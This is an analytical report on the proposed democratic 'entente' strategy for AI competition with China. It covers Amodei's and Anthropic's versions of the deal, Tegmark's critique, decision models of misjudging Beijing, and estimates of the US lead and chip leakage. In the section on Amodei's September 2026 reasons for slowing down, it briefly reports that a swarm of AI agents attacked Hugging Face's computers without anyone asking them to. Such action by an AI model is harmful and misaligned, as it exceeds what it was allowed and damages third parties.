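# The democratic AI entente: how building a lead first and offering China a deal later fares if China's intentions are misjudged

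## What is the entente strategy, and how could it be wrong about China?

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle very powerful artificial intelligence. A coalition led by the United States would first gain a clear lead in the technology and keep its rivals, above all China, short of the hardware they need to catch up. It would share the benefits with countries that join and, once its position was strong enough, offer the remaining rivals a deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version in an October 2024 essay that is mostly about medicine, poverty and work.

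Building a lead first and offering a deal later is a bet on China's intentions. The coalition loses little by delaying talks if China would have raced regardless of any offer. But if China would have accepted mutual limits at the start, the coalition has missed a possible agreement and given China reasons to race in the meantime.

Several of the strategy's main texts come from Amodei and Anthropic, who have a commercial stake in it because Anthropic sells advanced AI models and limits on Chinese access to chips hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check their arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

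### The strategy as Amodei stated it

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls the strategy his "current guess" at how democracies could hold the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. ("Powerful AI" is his preferred term for roughly what others call artificial general intelligence, or AGI: systems that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people.)

The coalition begins by securing its chip supply chain, because AI developers need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs their models. Democracies start with an advantage, since the United States and its allies are the main or only producers of state-of-the-art chips, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The coalition then trains bigger models on more compute as fast as it can.

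Meanwhile the entente blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The United States was already using them when Amodei wrote. It introduced the first controls on chipmaking equipment in 2019 and on AI chips in 2022, then tightened them in each of the next three years, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of compute to most countries, but the US government has since rescinded that rule. Smugglers have carried advanced chips into China despite the controls, so the controls probably delay China's access rather than block it.

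Under Amodei's plan, the coalition uses its lead as both a stick and a carrot. The stick is "robust military superiority", gained through AI. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to a wider and wider group of countries in return for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries obtain civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the plan expects the worst adversaries to become isolated, until the same bargain is their best option too. They would then "give up competing with democracies" in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

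Amodei almost certainly means China in this passage, though he does not name it. A few paragraphs earlier, he writes that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, that this "very much didn't happen", and that a second Cold War now seems to be on the way. So he proposes the strategy already aware that one American hope about China was misplaced.

He asks only for a temporary lead, but he hopes the coalition can turn it into a durable advantage. If all goes well, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

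And the bargain is lopsided. Nothing in the passage has the coalition slow down or accept limits of its own. Amodei adds a little later that democracies with superior AI might supply channels of information that autocracies lack the technical means to block. A Communist Party official could fairly read that as a plan for the Party's removal. (Later versions of the deal differ on some of these points.)

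In a footnote, Amodei credits the term "entente" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American research institution, which he says sets out roughly the strategy he describes. Two years later, no RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared. RAND has published much related work, including *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a survey of six archetypal American strategies by Mazarr and Agachi (2025).

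Amodei uses "entente" for an alliance against the rival, but in one RAND report it means close to the opposite, a settlement with the rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which the players advise the American president. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were ready to give up some of the American advantage to reach "an entente with China", even though the scenario had opened with China racing.

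### Why the lead should come first

The main motive for the entente strategy is fear of AI-enabled autocracy. Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no comparable tendency towards democracy and peace. If anything, he worries about the reverse, because AI is likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to stop authoritarian states from overpowering them and partly to help the people living under those states.

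People within a democracy could also misuse such a position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize power. They argue that exclusive access to the AI makes this easier because it gives the plotters unmatched help with political strategy, propaganda and finding holes in constitutional safeguards. A large lead held by one government and a few companies seems close to exclusive access.

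The stakes are also military. *The three main doctrines* describes how the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, and so make its own dominance permanent. The paper also warns that AI, added to China's industrial base and military-strategic advantages, could help China to a commanding lead in everything. If second place is permanent, coming first matters more than almost anything else a government does. But it is unclear whether it would be permanent. Players in an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran wanted the US government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI brings a durable advantage, which suggests they did not think anyone could tell them yet.

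The third reason is that a team far ahead of its rivals has no need to hurry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that if a joint public-private project of the United States and its allies had a clear lead, it would be under less pressure to beat a competitor and could put the time into security and thorough testing. This seems right, but it works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and a coalition that got ahead by scaling quickly may find it hard to slow down. The argument also applies better to one joint project than to the present arrangement, in which several American companies are racing one another, because a lead over China would not remove the pressure they put on each other.

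### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He reports that the strategy was gaining ground in national-security, AI safety and technology circles, where some people privately called it "crush China". He objects mainly to Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly", which he interprets as racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argues, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If it does, the two sides would be in what he calls a suicide race. Unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both would lose massively as soon as either one finished.

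The two kinds of race differ only in degree. Let *c* be the probability that whoever builds AGI first can control it. If control holds, the outcome is worth *W* to the winner and *L* to the loser. If control fails, both sides suffer the same catastrophe, worth *X*. Winning is then worth *cW* + (1 − *c*)*X* and losing is worth *cL* + (1 − *c*)*X*. The catastrophe terms are identical, so the advantage of winning over losing is *c*(*W* − *L*). When *c* is near 1, this is an arms race, but as *c* falls towards 0, each side has less and less reason to care who wins.

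Amodei and Tegmark disagree about *c*, though perhaps less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Tegmark grants that the strategy's advocates believe AI could take over, and says they merely predict they will keep control. Amodei, in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough to wield the power that is coming. The two may differ just as much about *L*. One reader who replied to Tegmark's post thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarianism. If losing to China means autocracy for good, then *W* − *L* is enormous, and who wins matters even if *c* is modest. That still would not show that racing is wise, because racing may itself lower *c*, as Tegmark claims it does.

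Researchers at RAND have since modeled much the same trade-off mathematically. In their model, a state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Each government acts on its own perception of the danger and has to guess at the other's.

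Tegmark's alternative also depends on a guess about China. He proposes that every country press ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and hold back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees like those regulators already demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects Washington and Beijing each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. They would then have reason to align their standards and press the rest of the world to follow.

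This plan is attractive partly because it does not require a treaty first. But if Beijing believed it could control AGI, or wanted to win badly enough to run the risk, it would not see its self-interest that way, and Tegmark says little about what to do then. His claim that Western racing leads China to race is plausible, but he asserts it more than he argues for it. The claim also does not apply if China would race anyway.

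### Two Chinas and two mistakes

In this report, China is *willing* if Beijing would have accepted an early offer of verified mutual restraint, in which each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. China is *determined* if Beijing would race whatever anyone offered, or would sign an agreement and cheat.

A coalition can misjudge China in two ways. *Mistaken distrust* is treating a willing China as determined, which leads to an unnecessary race. *Mistaken trust* is treating a determined China as willing, so the coalition holds back or hands over benefits while China catches up in secret.

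| | China is willing | China is determined |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition treats China as determined (builds its lead, denies chips, isolates holdouts) | Mistaken distrust: a race that an early offer could have prevented | Sound: the lead protects the coalition |
| Coalition treats China as willing (offers the bargain and expects China to keep it) | Sound: both sides keep a deal | Mistaken trust: China takes the benefits and goes on racing |

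A coalition that follows Amodei's plan starts in the top row of the table and ends in the bottom row. It acts as if China were determined until the holdouts are isolated, and then it offers China a deal. That deal works only if China accepts it and intends to keep it.

This could lead the coalition to make both mistakes, one after the other. Suppose Beijing is willing to make a deal in the first year, but the coalition wrongly distrusts it, makes no offer, cuts off China's supply of chips and builds up its own military superiority. Chinese leaders conclude that only an AGI of their own will keep them safe, and by the time the coalition offers a deal, they intend to have one whatever they sign. The coalition then makes the opposite mistake by trusting them to keep the deal.

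Amodei can fairly reply that his final bargain does not rest on Chinese goodwill. Isolation and military superiority are meant to change Beijing's incentives, so that even a government that would race today will one day do better by settling. For that to work, the lead must be so large and lasting that Beijing sees no hope of winning by competing further, and the coalition must be able to catch cheating. The coalition must also still want to make the offer, and to honour it, once it is far ahead. This last condition raises a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

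How sure a coalition needs to be of China's intentions depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose it puts the probability that China is willing at *p*, the harm from mistaken distrust at *D*, and the harm from mistaken trust at *T*. Treating China as determined then has an expected harm of *pD*, and treating it as willing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*T*. Distrust is the better policy as long as *p* is below *T*/(*T* + *D*). If the two harms are equal, that threshold is 50%. If mistaken trust is nine times as bad, the coalition should distrust China unless it is more than 90% sure that China is willing. This model is crude because it allows only one choice, made once, between two pure policies, but it explains how people who agree about China can disagree about strategy. Amodei fears autocracy, which makes *T* very large. Tegmark fears uncontrolled AI, which makes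 *D* very large, because he thinks a needless race probably ends in catastrophe. The players in RAND's exercise were divided in a similar way, and their advice depended on which danger they feared more.

Real governments are more divided than the table suggests. Party leaders might want limits on systems that could slip out of their control, while the military wants the same capabilities as the Pentagon and companies want chips and customers. Such a leadership could sign an agreement in good faith while others in the country cheated, so even a mostly willing China would need checking. A reviewer in Current Affairs faults Amodei for a "shockingly simplistic" view of the world as good democracies and bad autocracies, and the two-case scheme has a similar flaw if read as a description of Beijing.

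China's published plans do not settle what it intends either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can want a leading industry and still accept limits on its most dangerous products, so the plan fits a China willing to accept a deal about as well as one determined to win the race.

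China's intentions also change, partly in response to American policy. When Amodei published his essay, China had been under American controls on chipmaking equipment for about five years. A Chinese drive to make its own advanced chips could be a sign of determination, but a China willing to accept a deal would do the same if it had lost its suppliers. Nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved without the controls.

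## What would China be offered, and when?

The entente strategy promises China a deal, but the terms are not settled. Amodei, Anthropic and one earlier writer published five versions of the deal between June 2024 and September 2026. The versions differ on what China gives up, what it gets, when the offer comes and who makes it. Some differences are large enough that Beijing could accept one version and refuse another.

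Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the earliest version, *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed four months later. The other three versions date from 2026. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on the competition with China, came out in May. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in much more detail than before. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development, with a three-step plan that ends in coordination with authoritarian governments.

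| Version | What China gives up | What China receives | What triggers the offer | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The race to superintelligence; it also accepts non-proliferation and safety rules | Non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits | It becomes clear that the United States will win | The US government |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Competing with democracies | A share of the benefits, and no fight with a stronger enemy | China's isolation as the coalition grows | The coalition |
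| Anthropic, May 2026 | Unspecified "cooperation" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | Not stated | A large lead, ideally 12 to 24 months by 2028 | The United States and its allies |
| Amodei, June 2026 | AI-powered repression, and AI development outside the coalition's safety standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment, mutual defence, medical and economic cooperation | China's readiness to meet the coalition's standards | A coalition of sovereign states |
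| Amodei, September 2026 | At the least, AI-assisted bioweapons; at the most, AI development itself during a pause | Matching limits on the democracies, but no chips | None stated | The United States and other democratic governments |

### Defeat, membership or mutual limits

The two versions from 2024 ask China to accept defeat, and Aschenbrenner is open about this. He thinks an arms-control treaty signed during a close race would be very unstable, because either side could break out of it and a few months' advantage might be decisive. So he would wait until the United States was clearly going to win. Chinese leaders would then negotiate because they had no better choice. The United States would still have a reason to make a deal, since a cornered rival might try sabotage or a last-ditch attack.

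If Washington waits until victory is certain to offer China a deal, there may be no offer during the most dangerous months. Beijing will also see the evidence that convinces Washington it is about to win, perhaps while China can still do something about it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

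In Amodei's June 2026 version, the offer is membership in a coalition. Its members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other with AI and adopt compatible rules for testing dangerous models. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first. Amodei would then welcome countries that are "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually joins. He would "contain and outcompete" any regimes that stay out because they are committed to repression.

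The September version proposes mutual limits, which could be set at any of the four levels described in the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei models this on SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

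Amodei does not expect the more ambitious agreements soon. He considers a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. *Silly* (2026), a blog post by a critic who thinks any such deal with Beijing would be suicidal, quotes Amodei as hoping that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to the bioweapons ban when they met that month. In the same remarks, he called a speed limit "very difficult", because both militaries want faster AI.

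These differences matter for judging China's intentions. A China willing to accept mutual limits could still refuse to stop competing while the democracies carried on, or to join a club that required it to govern differently. If Beijing rejected either offer from Washington, many Americans would conclude that China was determined to race, and they could easily be wrong. Only an offer of mutual limits comes close to testing whether China is determined to race.

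Even mutual limits can favour one side, depending on what they limit. Suppose Chinese developers need a year at their present pace to reach the level of today's American models. If both countries halve their pace, the Chinese developers need two years to reach that level, and the gap in capability never closes. If both countries instead agree on a ceiling, a level of capability beyond which neither will build, the Americans reach it first and wait there while the Chinese catch up.

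Amodei prefers a pacing limit that keeps the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", as TechRadar quotes him. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to prepare to threaten to throttle trade, so that Beijing has a reason to sign a mutual deal. If he is right about China's objection, offering only a speed limit would still partly mean asking China to accept defeat, though this is a much milder request than the one Amodei made in 2024.

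### Non-interference and repression

Aschenbrenner would guarantee that the winners leave China's internal affairs alone, which conflicts with the terms of Amodei's coalition. Amodei requires members to reject AI-powered repression and to adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. Those include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

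These terms are demanding because the Chinese Communist Party would have to dismantle tools it relies on to govern in order to join the coalition. According to Anthropic, the Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and its security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the population of Xinjiang.

Amodei also writes that each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The two statements can both be true, because a state that signs a human-rights treaty uses its own authority to accept a limit. But this would do little to reassure Party leaders, because the coalition would deny them chips until they used their authority as it wanted. They might also recall Amodei's 2024 remark about channels of information that autocracies cannot block.

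A coalition therefore has to choose between promising non-interference and insisting on political reform. If it promises non-interference, it may share powerful technology with a government that uses it for surveillance, and it gives up on preventing AI-enabled autocracy in the country that worries Amodei most. Insisting on reform would deny the Party confidence that it will stay in power, which it probably values more than any quantity of chips. The choice matters most if China is willing to make a deal, because a political condition could then prevent a safety agreement that both governments wanted.

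The coalition could split the offer in two. It could seek limits on dangerous AI from any government that accepts verification, and keep chips and the other benefits for governments that also change how they rule. Amodei's September plan comes close to this. In its third step, democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The difficulty he raises there is checking compliance, and he doesn't mention political reform. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and he wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

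Splitting the offer makes it politically easier for Beijing to accept, but also means it contains less. China would gain American restraint, a lower risk of catastrophe and perhaps some shared information. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think the technology is.

A columnist in The New Indian Express applies a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The columnist thinks Amodei has this outcome in mind when he asks for tighter chip controls. But in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and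 cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The model is too simple to settle what China would do, but it does suggest that the offer should include evidence of danger. The United States would give up far less by sharing such evidence than by supplying chips.

### From a prerequisite to a plan without a fixed order

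Anthropic's and Amodei's account of when to talk to China changed considerably during 2026. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* had already listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects that deserved more attention at the next summit. In May 2026 Anthropic went further, calling building and keeping a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but it doesn't say what terms Washington should seek or what it should offer in return.

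The paper leaves room for some earlier contact. Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts whenever they are possible, and says only that the prospects for engagement are "best" when the American advantage is large. But discussions with experts are much less than an offer between governments.

Anthropic also expects an ongoing contest for advantage, with no point at which one side has conclusively won. That is probably more realistic than Aschenbrenner's picture, but it removes his trigger for offering China a deal, which is the moment when American victory is certain. Someone instead has to decide that a particular lead is large enough to start bargaining, and there will always be an argument for waiting until it is larger. Without a clear trigger, the Chinese government can't tell when the offer is due or whether it is late.

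By September, Amodei was writing that his three steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". In the first, companies admit outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. In the second, AI developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, but governments could start on it immediately. This departs from the original sequence, in which the coalition would isolate its rivals before offering them anything.

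Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down, neither of which concerns China. The first is that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. His opinion of Beijing had not softened. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Of the two mistakes, Amodei had come to think that a needless race would do more harm than he had previously thought, but there is no sign that he thought China was any more likely to be willing to make a deal.

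In May the lead was mainly a source of bargaining power, but in September it also determined how much time the democracies could spend on safety. Bauschard reports Amodei arguing that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Yet in May Anthropic had claimed only that the American lead in model intelligence was "at least several months". If the lead is well under a year, the democracies can't get all the time he wants by slowing down alone. The rest has to come from widening the lead or from an agreement with China. He proposes to pursue both, though widening the lead may well make an agreement harder to reach.

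In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restated the third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads this objection as applying to a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everyone. If Amodei would refuse a pause even with China's full participation, the top level of the September ladder was never on offer.

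Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would seek a deal first, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait for proof of victory before making an offer. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead would last. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

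### Who could make the offer

None of these writers can commit the United States to anything. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators to its own offices, but it can't lift export controls, restrain its American competitors or promise that Washington will leave the Communist Party alone. Even the second of Amodei's steps would need an exemption from competition law, because rivals aren't otherwise allowed to agree to slow down. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls his proposals a strong baseline but adds that they "cannot come from a single company".

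The US government has much more power over Anthropic than Anthropic has over it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. It also cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials who read Anthropic's proposals may reasonably wonder whether they come from a private company or from part of the American security establishment.

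Some critics object to the industry setting the terms at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but questions whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also objects to the coalition, and proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Beijing would probably find such a body easier to accept than a coalition of its rivals. But the UN has no advanced chips to offer and cannot order American companies to slow down, so any serious bargain would still need Washington's agreement.

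Washington would also need the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for any deal that gave China access to the chip supply chain, because their companies make essential parts of it. Congress may limit what a president can trade. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), all meant to tighten the restrictions. A president can usually relax an executive rule more easily than a statute. If Congress wrote the denial of chips into law, it would strengthen the coalition's pressure on China but make it harder for a future president to offer access in a deal.

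President Trump has shown little interest in the larger bargain. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he opposed calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express adds that he called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, and that Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Amodei had won the support of the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, but the technology writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes Trump and Xi as the two people who hold the keys to any agreement.

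The administration accepts some forms of caution. Amodei credits it with a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China and with encouraging further cooperation, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So as of late 2026 the official American position is to stay ahead, keep a channel open for emergencies and reject a slowdown. The hotline resembles the incident-sharing that Amodei proposed in a single sentence, but Trump has rejected the pacing that the rest of the September offer depends on.

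## How large is the American lead, and how large must it be?

Anthropic says the present lead is "at least several months". More exact measurements mostly fall between four and eight months, short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic wants by 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and works out how long ago a leading model first scored as well as the best follower does now. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, uses a similar method with its own choice of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from its British counterpart, UK AISI, covers only hacking skills.

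| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, many kinds of test | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many kinds of test | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
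| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use them to estimate how advanced Chinese AI is. This could make China look further behind than it is, because Chinese companies don't publish the parameters of some of their models. It made little difference in April 2026, when Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

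The choice of tests matters more. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model completes the task correctly with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then looks for an American model whose ability is similar to the Chinese model's.

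By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only about two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of nine tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, so developers had little chance to train on those two. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science test, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

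Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, meaning the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it trailed the best American models at hacking in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after its release. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models ran code of their choice in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none.

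A task that every good model can finish won't reveal a gap in ability. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven Chinese and American models to build an online coffee shop, and most of the shops worked perfectly. The models differed mainly in price: K3's shop cost $11.91, while the one built by Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. Popularity rankings can also hide a gap. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings behind that figure, 1,503 against 1,464, on a scale built from people's votes for the answer they prefer. If the ratings work like chess ratings, the American model wins about 56% of the votes, which is compatible with a gap of eight months on hard problems.

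Most of the estimates in months also measure the time since an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. China may need longer than that to match today's best American one. yaroslavvb (2026) makes this distinction in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. That matched an American model 3.4 months older, but the best American model had already reached 60. Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag likewise corresponds to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight months to make that improvement.

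The gap seems to have narrowed until mid-2026 and then widened. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, and its later figure was four to seven. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests that the overall gap could reach nine months, but this is a projection. None of these methods can account for unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer.

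### From chips to months

Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach because the American advantage in compute is much larger than the advantage in models. It cites an analysis of the product roadmaps of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading American and Chinese designers of AI chips. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but it relies on the companies' plans and leaves out other chipmakers on both sides. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

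*China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk, gives larger ratios. It reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much. The second ratio is smaller because China uses American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much compute, and the American advantage would rise from about 16 times to about 48, close to the production ratio.

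Anthropic's figure of 11 is lower than 16, even though it assumes tighter controls. The two estimates must cover different chips or different years, so neither is exact. The difference affects the length of the lead less than one might expect. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put the United States about 13 months ahead. The institute also thinks that distillation closes about half of that gap. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

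Those numbers fit a rule in which each doubling of the compute advantage adds about 3.25 months to the lead, so an advantage of *R* times gives a lead of about 3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

| American compute as a multiple of China's | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 months |
| 11 | 11 months |
| 16 | 13 months |
| 50 | 18 months |
| 167 | 24 months |

The rule extrapolates far from one estimate and assumes that talent, data and ideas are equal. Still, it suggests that the upper end of Anthropic's target is much harder to reach than the lower end. The United States could reach a 12-month lead with roughly its present advantage if it stopped every leak. To reach 24 months by compute alone, it would need more than three times even its advantage in production.

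### How a lead leaks

Some American hardware reaches China legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, though Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it. Chinese firms have also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, according to 80,000 Hours. Other hardware is smuggled in. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

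Chinese companies get more access to restricted American chips by renting them than by any other means. When Anthropic wrote in May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could train its models in a data centre abroad on chips it was not allowed to buy. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

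By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware relays reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed its releases. This is early evidence that closing a leak slows Chinese companies, although American companies were improving their defences against distillation at about the same time.

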